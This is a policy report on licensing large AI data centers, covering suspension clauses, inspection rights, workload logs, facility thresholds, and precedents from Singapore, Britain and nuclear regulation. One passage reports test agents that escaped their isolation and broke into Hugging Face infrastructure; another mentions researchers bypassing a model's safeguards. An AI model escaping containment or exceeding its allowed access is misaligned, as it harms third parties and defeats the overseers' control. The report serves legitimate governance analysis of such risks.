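# Suspension Clauses and Inspection Rights in Licenses for Large AI Data Centers

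## What an operating license for an AI data center would do

An operating license is legal permission to run a facility, and it lasts only while the holder meets its conditions. Nuclear power stations and many telecommunications networks run under such licenses. AI data centers, where companies train and run artificial intelligence, generally do not. Their owners need permission to build and to connect to the grid, but they don't need ongoing permission for the computing itself. A government could use a license to set the terms for stopping a data center in an emergency, so that the company would know how to carry out the order and officials could check that it had.

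### The facility

The sites that matter most are the largest. A frontier-scale cluster is a group of AI chips, on one site or linked sites, big enough to train or run the most capable models. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits. Engineers pack the chips tightly because they have to exchange data quickly, and fast network links between racks let many thousands of chips work on one computation. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside the building, large enough to see in satellite images, then get rid of the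 heat. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as a reserve, so cutting the grid connection would not by itself stop such a site. The plans for one site built for the AI company Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

Analysts measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 1.1 million, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates, and cost $35.8 billion. Its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 percent. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them, so an order to stop the data center would affect all three businesses. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every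 seven months since August 2024.

AI data centers are used for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes, while the speed of a cluster is measured in FLOP per second. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what Colossus 2 now holds. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

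Halting a large data center would restrict training more than it would restrict the use of finished models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Suspending operations at a large site would stop a training run, at least until someone moves the checkpoint elsewhere, but it would not stop people from running a model whose weights have already left the site. A license would still cover a good deal of inference because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the providers that allocate training clusters also serve requests to finished models. The same paper reports the opposing view that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made control through a few big computing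 providers partly obsolete.

### How a license differs from a permit, a register or a statute

A building permit covers construction. It has little effect after inspectors approve the finished building, and it gives officials no say in what the chips compute.

A registration duty lasts longer but requires less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering every cluster above a threshold of speed or memory, so that developers cannot evade rules about models by hiding the hardware. The United States had a related duty from October 2023 to January 2025, under an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and disclose how they managed the risks. Officials can use a register to locate clusters, but they need a separate power to stop them from running.

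A general statute can give a regulator enforcement powers without a license. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. But such a statute applies to companies that never had to ask permission to operate. The authority has to make its case against a business that is already running and can keep running while the two sides dispute the fine.

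A company would have to apply for a license and accept its terms before switching on a data center, including the conditions under which it must shut down. Those terms would bind the company for as long as the data center runs. If the company breaks them, it can lose its license, and a site that cost $35.8 billion earns nothing while it is shut down. One AI company has already faced this sanction on a small scale. In 2021, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permit it had given Pony.ai to test driverless cars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies similar logic to chips, suggesting that governments make a company's ability to amass computing power conditional on compliance.

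(Engineers also use the word "license" for something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out very large jobs only while they held a current cryptographic key, which the issuer could decline to renew. That is a lock inside the hardware. An operating license is a legal instrument, and it could require such a lock or do without one.)

### Four duties, and the reason to settle them early

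The licensee, the company that holds the license and answers for its conditions, would take on four duties.

An operating license would require the operator to obey halt orders, which are legally binding instructions to stop some or all computing at the facility. The license's suspension clause would set who may issue such an order, on what grounds, and how fast the operator must comply. The license may also set limits in advance and require the operator to stop if it breaches them, without waiting for an order.

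It would admit inspectors, who would have an inspection right to enter, examine equipment and records, and question staff.

It would keep a workload log, a record of which chips ran what kind of job, for whom and for how long.

The license holder would also maintain a shutdown procedure, the written and rehearsed steps for taking the site from normal operation to a stopped state that an outsider can check.

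The case for agreeing all this in advance is strongest for people who worry about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to correct them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list it first among the reasons governments might want to call a halt, and argue that the means must exist before anyone needs them. They rated periodic inspection of data centers, continuous monitoring and site-level controls "high" for technical readiness, meaning that these face no technological hurdle. They rated enforcement built into the chips "low" because it lacks even working prototypes. They call these grades preliminary, but if the grades are roughly right, site-level measures mainly lack legal authority and practice, and a license can provide both.

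Barnett argues that governments do not have to decide today whether AI development needs restraining, but they do have to keep the ability to restrain it, and they may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it. For instance, once a company has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove to anyone else that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while the burden is relatively small. The size of that burden is disputable, since inspections, logs and drills cost money and expose trade secrets. There is also a political drawback, because halting measures are, as Barnett and colleagues themselves say, a significant expansion of governmental authority. A written clause helps a little here, because it limits the official who gives the order as well as the company that receives it.

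*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often the legal authority to stop an AI system is missing. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, then resolved their disagreements. Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central, 972 involved no stop. In 632 of those, a stop had been possible but the means or the authority for it was absent. In 506 of the 632, the gap was legal, meaning the technology existed but nobody had the power to require its use. Institutions such as companies, agencies and courts made 209 of the 241 stops that did happen, and automatic cutoffs inside the system made the other 32.

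This argument for halt powers is weaker than it looks when the concern is loss of control. Among agentic systems, which pursue an objective over many steps with little supervision, the balance reverses, and the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and consists mostly of vehicles and robots, with only six software agents. It does suggest that a right to order a halt is of little use without a tested way to carry it out, which is why it makes sense to ask for a rehearsed procedure in the same document.

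In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents under reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and got out onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An official with the power to order a halt on the first day would not have known whom to send the order to. Workload logs would at least have given investigators records to search.

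### June 2026: a halt without a license

A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to an AI model, though nobody had settled the terms for such an order. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The company received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

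The directive was an export control that suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, the company cut off both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Most users were without Fable 5 for 19 days. According to the primary source, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Other accounts differ slightly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the period down to two weeks, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under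 new bipartisan bill* places the whole restoration in June.

Judged only as a halt, the episode succeeded, because one letter on a Friday afternoon took two models offline around the world. It is therefore fair to ask what a license would have added.

An operating license would first address the problem of scope. The government aimed its order at foreigners but affected everyone, because the only tool it had sorted people by nationality and the company's systems did not. An order about foreign access also does not reach a training run that involves only Americans, and this one did not require any chips to stop. Anthropic's two statements do not describe any government check that the models had gone offline. The halt worked because the company chose to comply, and a suspension clause backed by an inspection right would rely less on goodwill.

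The grounds for the directive were also unclear. Perez notes that it is still unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic, which received it. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive was prompted by a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A license would not have settled whether a narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a product on that scale, but it could have specified who decides and what evidence they must produce.

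The process for reopening also had to be invented. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and government researchers tested it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Perez points out that this was a staged reopening conditioned on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit. The process was even less formal for OpenAI, which delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest and under voluntary agreements.

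### Where the law stands in December 2026

No country appears to license AI data centers on the condition that the operator obey halt orders. The best evidence is Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, Asia, international bodies and companies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. The survey covers instruments written for AI, so it could have missed a halt duty in a country's telecommunications or infrastructure law.

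Korea's law comes closest in wording to a suspension clause. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or physical safety are in imminent danger. Perez doubts that this would work in practice because the power is spread across the whole government without an organization to support its use. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension when a serious incident occurs. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control, but gives no public authority the right to use it.

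The US federal government has so far favored voluntary measures over licensing. An executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary early access to new models for officials, and specifies that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". California came closer to licensing in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed the bill. The closest current proposals are the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and an amendment proposed in Britain.

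Data centers have attracted plenty of regulation this year, nearly all of it about building them. The best-known example is New York's Executive Order 62, which is narrower than headlines about a statewide moratorium suggest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on July 14. It pauses discretionary environmental permits from one state agency for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains. Applications that the agency had already declared complete can go ahead, and so can local building permits. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*. WilmerHale's *Using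 Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* calls it a one-year moratorium, but the year is Hochul's estimate.

More than 130 data centers already operate in New York, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The state's permitting order doesn't apply to them unless they want to expand. It creates no power to halt or inspect a data center, or to ask what its chips are being used for. Texas likewise acted on new sites when it suspended 17 construction permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. Even the federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, which explicitly addresses the dangers of AI, would stop construction but leave existing clusters running.

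Courts have also begun to hear challenges to some of these pauses, which governments imposed in a hurry. WilmerHale describes a Texas county that adopted a moratorium, faced a $100 million lawsuit from a developer who argued that it had no power to do so, and rescinded the measure after two weeks. Imperial County, in California, is defending a freeze in court. The company suing it wants to build a data center bigger than any now in the state. It argues that the county may pass an emergency ordinance only against a "current and immediate threat", and that local opposition alone doesn't qualify. At a hearing in July, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified the freeze.

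## Which facilities are covered and who holds the license

A company has to know whether it needs a license before it switches its chips on, so the law must define covered facilities in terms that an engineer can check against a building plan. The most detailed American attempt at such a definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would ban construction rather than license facilities, but a licensing law could borrow its definition.

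Under the definition, a facility is the buildings and equipment that a single company or corporate group owns or operates on one site, or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites. It is an AI data center if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or at least 20 kilowatts available for a single rack.

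The rack test is sensible because an ordinary rack draws around 10 kilowatts and a current AI rack over 100, so a threshold can easily separate them. A company could still stay under the threshold by using older, air-cooled chips and putting only about a dozen in each rack. The site would then be covered only by the words "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. That vagueness helps against evasion but is awkward in a licensing law, because running a site without a license is normally an offense and the owner of 15 megawatts of AI chips could not tell from the text whether it was committing one.

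Singapore has already passed a law requiring operating licenses for data centers, though it is not aimed at AI. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) requires a license for any data center with a "critical IT load" of 3 megawatts or more. That figure covers computing and network equipment but not cooling, so a site at the threshold draws more than 3 megawatts in total. A second license, for services that many businesses depend on, applies to data centers of 10 megawatts or more and to cloud companies with at least S$100 million in average annual revenue from users in Singapore. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers cross the higher thresholds.

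A regulator could also decide which facilities to cover by counting their chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect university laboratories and small companies.

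The 2023 US executive order covered training runs based on their total computation, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that companies also had to report large data centers and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. Total FLOP is a poor test for a facility license because the same site can run a small job one month and a record-breaking one the next, and the regulator has to decide whether to license the site before either starts. Computing speed suits a license better, since it depends on the hardware and determines how long a job of a given size will take.

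### Converting megawatts into training runs

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other overheads, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. Each can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but a training run typically gets perhaps 40 percent of that. The time a run takes is then

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For a run of 10^26 FLOP at 100 megawatts, the answer is about 41 days. The table applies the same sum to the other thresholds. Singapore's lines leave out cooling, so sites there could hold somewhat more chips than the table shows.

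| Threshold | H100s at the threshold | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | about 500 years |
| 3 megawatts (Singapore, data center license) | 2,100 | 3.7 years |
| 10 megawatts (Singapore, second license) | 7,100 | 13 months |
| 20 megawatts (U.S. Senate bill) | 14,000 | 200 days |
| 100 megawatts (for comparison) | 70,000 | 41 days |

On these figures, the Senate bill's 20 megawatts is a reasonable starting point for the threshold. A developer could do a 10^26 FLOP run at a site just below it, but the run would take more than half a year. A run the size of Grok 4's, which was five times larger, would take nearly three years.

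The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the higher one. A limit this low suits a worldwide halt, in which an unmonitored room of chips is itself a violation. A government that only wants to be able to stop its largest sites can set the limit hundreds of times higher.

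A government could also set a speed threshold first and derive the power threshold from it. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a cluster needs a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which requires 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts of power.

### How a threshold ages

The power needed for a given computing speed falls as chips improve. Colossus 2, the Memphis site, uses newer chips, and its estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment matches the speed of 1.1 million H100s. That is 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or between 1.0 and 1.3 kilowatts with the usual 20 to 50 percent added for cooling and other overheads. With this hardware, a 20-megawatt site finishes a 10^26 FLOP run in about 150 to 190 days instead of 200, and a site that finishes it in 90 days needs only 33 to 42 megawatts. A law with a 45-megawatt threshold would miss that faster site, but a threshold based on computing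 speed would still cover it.

Better algorithms make a much bigger difference. Scher and colleagues note that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, the model that takes our 20-megawatt H100 site 200 days to train today will take 68 days in a year and 23 days in two years, with the same chips. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

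The two proposals would move the threshold in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only the few largest developers. Scher and colleagues conclude that the minimum size of monitored clusters would have to shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance. The disagreement is about which models are dangerous. The threshold can rise if the main worry is that the next record-breaking model will be the first one nobody can control, but it has to fall if a particular level of ability is dangerous whoever reaches it. A falling threshold would eventually cover consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms instead, which no facility license could do.

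A license aimed at frontier-scale clusters would probably work better if it used both power and computing speed. Power is hard to hide because outsiders can see chillers and substations, so the regulator could use it to decide who has to report. It could then use speed to decide who needs the license. Singapore's officials can already demand information from anyone they have reason to believe is running a data center above the threshold. Keeping the thresholds in regulations would also help, because a ministry can revise those every year. The Senate bill puts its 20-megawatt threshold in the act itself, so only Congress could change it.

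### Landlord, cloud company and developer

Many data centers involve more than one company. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes enterprise sites, which one organization owns and uses itself, from co-location sites, where an operator rents space to customers. The big cloud companies build their own "hyperscale" sites and rent out computing power. Colossus 2 combines these arrangements, since SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with two other companies.

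Suppose an AI developer rents 30,000 chips from a cloud company, which keeps them in a landlord's building. The landlord controls the power, cooling and physical access. It can stop the chips by cutting the electricity, but doing so may also stop other tenants' work, and the developer would lose any work done since its last checkpoint. The cloud company can end one customer's jobs and leave the rest running. The developer can save its work before stopping, and it may be the only one of the three that knows where else the same model is running.

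The other duties divide in much the same way. Inspectors would need the landlord to let them into the building, the cloud company to give them access to the racks and job records, and the developer's staff to explain what a job was for. The cloud company can log which chips a customer used and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer was training a model or running one. The landlord's meters show little more than how much power the building drew. A realistic shutdown rehearsal would involve all three companies.

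If the law allows only one licensee, the best candidate is probably the company that runs the chips, because it can stop a single customer and keeps most of the records. Singapore's Parliament chose differently, passing a bill that defines the operator as whoever controls the site's operating, maintenance or environmental policies. If several companies do, the operator is the one with the most authority over those policies. The regulator therefore always knows which company to contact, but in a co-location building that company will often be the landlord, whose only way to stop a training run may be to cut the power.

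A single licensee can bind the other parties by contract. The license could forbid it to rent chips to anyone who has not agreed to obey halt orders, answer inspectors' questions and describe each job for the log. It could also require a similar agreement with the landlord. This is simple, but the regulator would have to enforce everything through the licensee. A cloud company may hesitate to cut off a customer that pays for most of the building, and a developer that breaches its contract would answer to the cloud company, not the state.

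Separate licenses would give the government direct authority over each company. Singapore does this in part, because a landlord can need the data center license while a large cloud company in the same building needs the second one for its services. But a developer needs neither license if it rents all its computing power. To cover such developers, an AI law would have to add a third license or make them parties to the cloud company's license before they could start a computing job above a certain size. The British amendment on emergency shutdowns similarly places duties on both data center operators and companies that deploy AI widely.

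An order has to reach a person who can act on it, whoever holds the license. Singapore requires a licensee based abroad to appoint someone in the country to accept notices, directions and orders. It also bars companies from transferring a license without the regulator's approval, so the halt duties could not lapse when a data center changed owners.

### Existing rules that could carry the conditions

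Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, could probably add halt terms to its licenses without new legislation. The law lets it impose any conditions it chooses on all licensees, a class of them or one company. Under the second license, it can also change the conditions later, after giving the company at least 28 days to comment. The government already plans to use conditions for more than engineering. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, from the digital ministry (MDDI), explains that promises companies make to win scarce data center capacity will become enforceable license terms. A court might still ask whether a condition about dangerous AI belongs in a law about reliability and energy use.

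The larger difficulty is that the law exists to keep data centers running. Holders of the second license must minimize unexpected interruptions and restore service quickly when they occur. In an emergency, a minister can order any person or organization to take whatever measures are needed, but only if the threat is to the *continuous* provision of the service. A halt order is an interruption, so a halt condition would have to explicitly override the license holder's duties to keep the service running, or a company that complied with it could breach another part of its license.

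The regulator can suspend the second license for up to a year, and one of the grounds is that it is undesirable in the public interest for the company to continue operating. But a suspension takes effect no sooner than 14 days after the regulator serves the order. That delay is fair when the purpose is to punish a company, but it is far too long if the regulator needs to stop a training run that has gone wrong.

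The data center license exempts government data centers in government buildings and those that universities and polytechnics devote to research. A country that copied these exemptions into an AI license would leave out the state's own clusters and perhaps some large academic ones.

Lee reports that two members of parliament asked during the debate whether the rules would drive investment to Singapore's rivals. Every member still supported the bill. Singapore is a weak test of this concern because land and power there are so scarce that companies compete for permission to build. Its data centers have about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in total, less than twice what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw.

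Britain has no such license, but it is about to regulate large data centers for the first time through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Commons passed the bill on June 16, 2026, and it reached committee in the House of Lords in September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government was still amending the bill on October 19, and the November 23 briefing by Clark and colleagues still lists the reforms as proposals. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that even after the bill becomes law, the duties will not take effect until secondary legislation and new codes of practice are in place.

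The bill treats data centers above certain megawatt thresholds as essential services and requires their operators to secure their networks. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a committee in February that capacity is a proxy for importance, and that smaller sites that supply essential services would come partly under separate rules for critical suppliers (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron's amendment in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data center of any size under the bill if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

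An AI license could allow the same kind of discretion for a site that deliberately stays just below the threshold. Ofcom would need a different test, though, because a training cluster may have no outside customers, and an outage there would barely affect the country, however dangerous the model inside. In another amendment, Kidron asks whether the bill's digital service rules cover chatbots and language models, so even the position of AI developers is unclear.

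The British bill borrows in part from NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, but Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* calls it a much more limited overhaul. The British government might be able to introduce halt and inspection terms sooner by adding them to the voluntary Data Centre Covenant it published in October. Under the covenant, developers of "strategic" sites that pass tests on the environment and local benefits get help with faster grid connections, and "exceptionally strategic" sites may run on their own gas turbines or other generators while they wait. Since a grid connection can take years, many companies might accept the added terms, but a company that already has power would have no reason to.

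### What escapes

The easiest way for a developer to avoid a 20-megawatt threshold is to build five 19-megawatt sites. Together they could run about 68,000 H100s, nearly as many as the 100-megawatt site in the example. The Senate bill adds up the power of "otherwise connected" sites under common control, so it would cover these sites if a court decided that a fiber-optic cable counts as a connection. The rule would not help if five unrelated companies owned the sites and rented them to the same developer.

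A license law could close that gap by counting the chips each developer uses, wherever they are. Cloud companies know what they rent to whom, so the records largely exist. A developer could respond by renting through subsidiaries or from several cloud companies, and the regulator would notice only by comparing those companies' customer lists. Splitting a training run also makes it less efficient, because the sites have to exchange data over slower links. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that the case for its whole scheme would be much weaker if that loss of efficiency became small enough.

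Clusters abroad are harder to reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A license that one country can suspend is therefore most useful against a danger at a particular site, such as a model that has escaped its operators' control, and much less useful for slowing the whole field.

The usual reply is to use chip supply as leverage. The U.S. Senate bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. This could persuade governments that depend on American chips to pass such laws, but it would not affect the chips they already have, and it would give other suppliers a larger market. Singapore's second license instead covers services that foreign companies provide to users in Singapore. It could apply to a foreign company selling access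 to a finished model, but not to a cluster that only trains models, because such a cluster has no users.

Some chips may be in places no regulator knows about. Scher and colleagues would look for them through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They reject registering only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Finding sites is easier for a domestic license, because a site big enough to matter today draws as much power as a town and has suppliers, neighbors and an electricity bill. It becomes harder as the licensing threshold falls and smaller sites are covered.

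Copied weights are the worst gap, because a license covers a particular place and the copies can be run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because afterward they would have to control the use of finished models as well as training, and by more invasive means. A license could reduce the risk of theft by requiring strong security, but this wouldn't help with models that companies publish on purpose. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. In 2024 no company met the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

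## How nuclear and telecommunications licenses let governments order a stop

A government cannot use a license to control copied model weights, but it can use one to stop the chips on a licensed site if the suspension clause works. Nuclear and telecommunications laws contain several such clauses. Regulators have used the nuclear ones on plants that are very expensive to leave idle, so there is some evidence of how well halt orders work when a company has strong reasons to resist.

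### How the United States orders a reactor to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and can suspend a license by serving an order on the company that holds it. The procedure is in *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

An order must state its grounds, which can be violations or "potentially hazardous conditions", so the NRC can stop a plant that has broken no rule. It must also specify the action the NRC is taking, the date it takes effect and the issues a hearing would cover. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. The company and anyone else the order may harm can demand a hearing in the same period.

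Because 20 days is too long to wait in an emergency, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the company willfully broke the rules. The company can ask the officer presiding over the hearing to lift the immediate effect, but it must produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have five days to reply. They must persuade the officer that "adequate evidence", a much lower standard than proof, supports both the grounds for the order and its urgency. The officer cannot suspend the order while considering the motion. Even if the officer grants the motion, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide otherwise.

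The full hearing can take far longer, and the rule allows delays for good cause. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) gives an example. In January 2006 the agency barred David Geisen, a former employee at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, starting at once. The first ruling on the order came in 2009 and the appeal decision in 2010, when the ban had nearly run out. A data center company in the same position could win its case only after its chips had become obsolete.

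A company can avoid the dispute by consenting to the order, but it then gives up its right to a hearing and to judicial review. Both sides have a reason to bargain before the NRC issues the order, because the NRC gets an order the company cannot challenge and the company gets a chance to influence the terms.

### Britain's condition 31

The British equivalent is Condition 31 of the standard nuclear site license, reproduced in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). If ONR directs it to, the licensee must shut down "any plant, operation or process on the site" within the period ONR specifies, and cannot restart it without ONR's consent.

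The condition doesn't list grounds, set a standard of evidence or mention a hearing. The direction must be in writing, and ONR can later change or withdraw it. A company that objected would have to rely on the general law, because the condition itself provides no basis for a challenge. This leaves companies uncertain, but it lets ONR use the power in almost any situation. ONR can give a licensee an hour or a month to comply, and can stop one process while the rest of the site keeps running.

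Other conditions let ONR halt the construction of new plant, a modification or experiment on existing plant, decommissioning work, or a change to the company's structure or staffing. The power to halt an experiment is probably the best model for AI, because a regulator will often want to stop one training run without cutting off users of the finished models running on the same site.

### Five reactors in March 1979

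On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered the operators of five reactors to shut them down within 48 hours because of an error in a computer program. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, had used the program to check whether pipes in the plants' safety systems would survive an earthquake, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979).

An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at the same time, and each movement puts a load on it. The program calculated these loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so one could offset the other. For loads of +10 and −8, the program would give a total of 2. The accepted methods were to add the sizes of the loads, which gives 18, or to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13. An earthquake would therefore put some pipes under far more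 stress than the designers had believed.

The operator of one of the five, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, had reported unexpectedly high stresses in October 1978, but NRC staff learned the cause only on March 8. The operator shut down the reactor the next day. NRC staff reviewed designs at Stone & Webster's offices over the weekend and found several pipes beyond their allowable stress. The NRC issued the orders on Tuesday, March 13, five days after learning the cause but more than four months after the operator's report. In later correspondence, NRC officials wrote that the slow discovery had "troubled" them.

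Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, ordered the two reactors at Surry, in Virginia, to stay shut even though nobody had found a broken pipe. He reasoned that an earthquake might disable several safety systems at once, including backups. Before restarting the reactors, the companies had to show that the plants were safe by redoing the calculations and fixing any pipes that did not pass.

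The shutdown orders were expensive for the companies, which had to rerun more than 200 computer analyses. In the best case, NRC staff expected the first reactor back at the end of April and the last in early June. By March 15 the head of a business in Maine, where one of the reactors stood, had sent President Carter a telegram about the orders, and the NRC wrote back to explain the engineering. However, two of the five reactors, Beaver Valley and one at Surry, were already down when the orders arrived, so the episode tested the agency's resolve less than shutting down five running reactors would have.

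### Peach Bottom in 1987

The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of staff conduct, not faulty equipment. On March 24, 1987, the agency received information that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The agency initially found that operators and supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and that plant managers either knew or should have known.

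The NRC's legal ground for the order was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988). The plant stayed closed for two years, until the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

This ground would be useful in an AI license. A regulator may be unable to say how dangerous a model is, but it can establish that a company hid an incident or that nobody was watching a training run overnight. But such judgments can be inconsistent. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, complains that the NRC treated sleeping staff far more gently in 2007 than in 1987, for no apparent reason.

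### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

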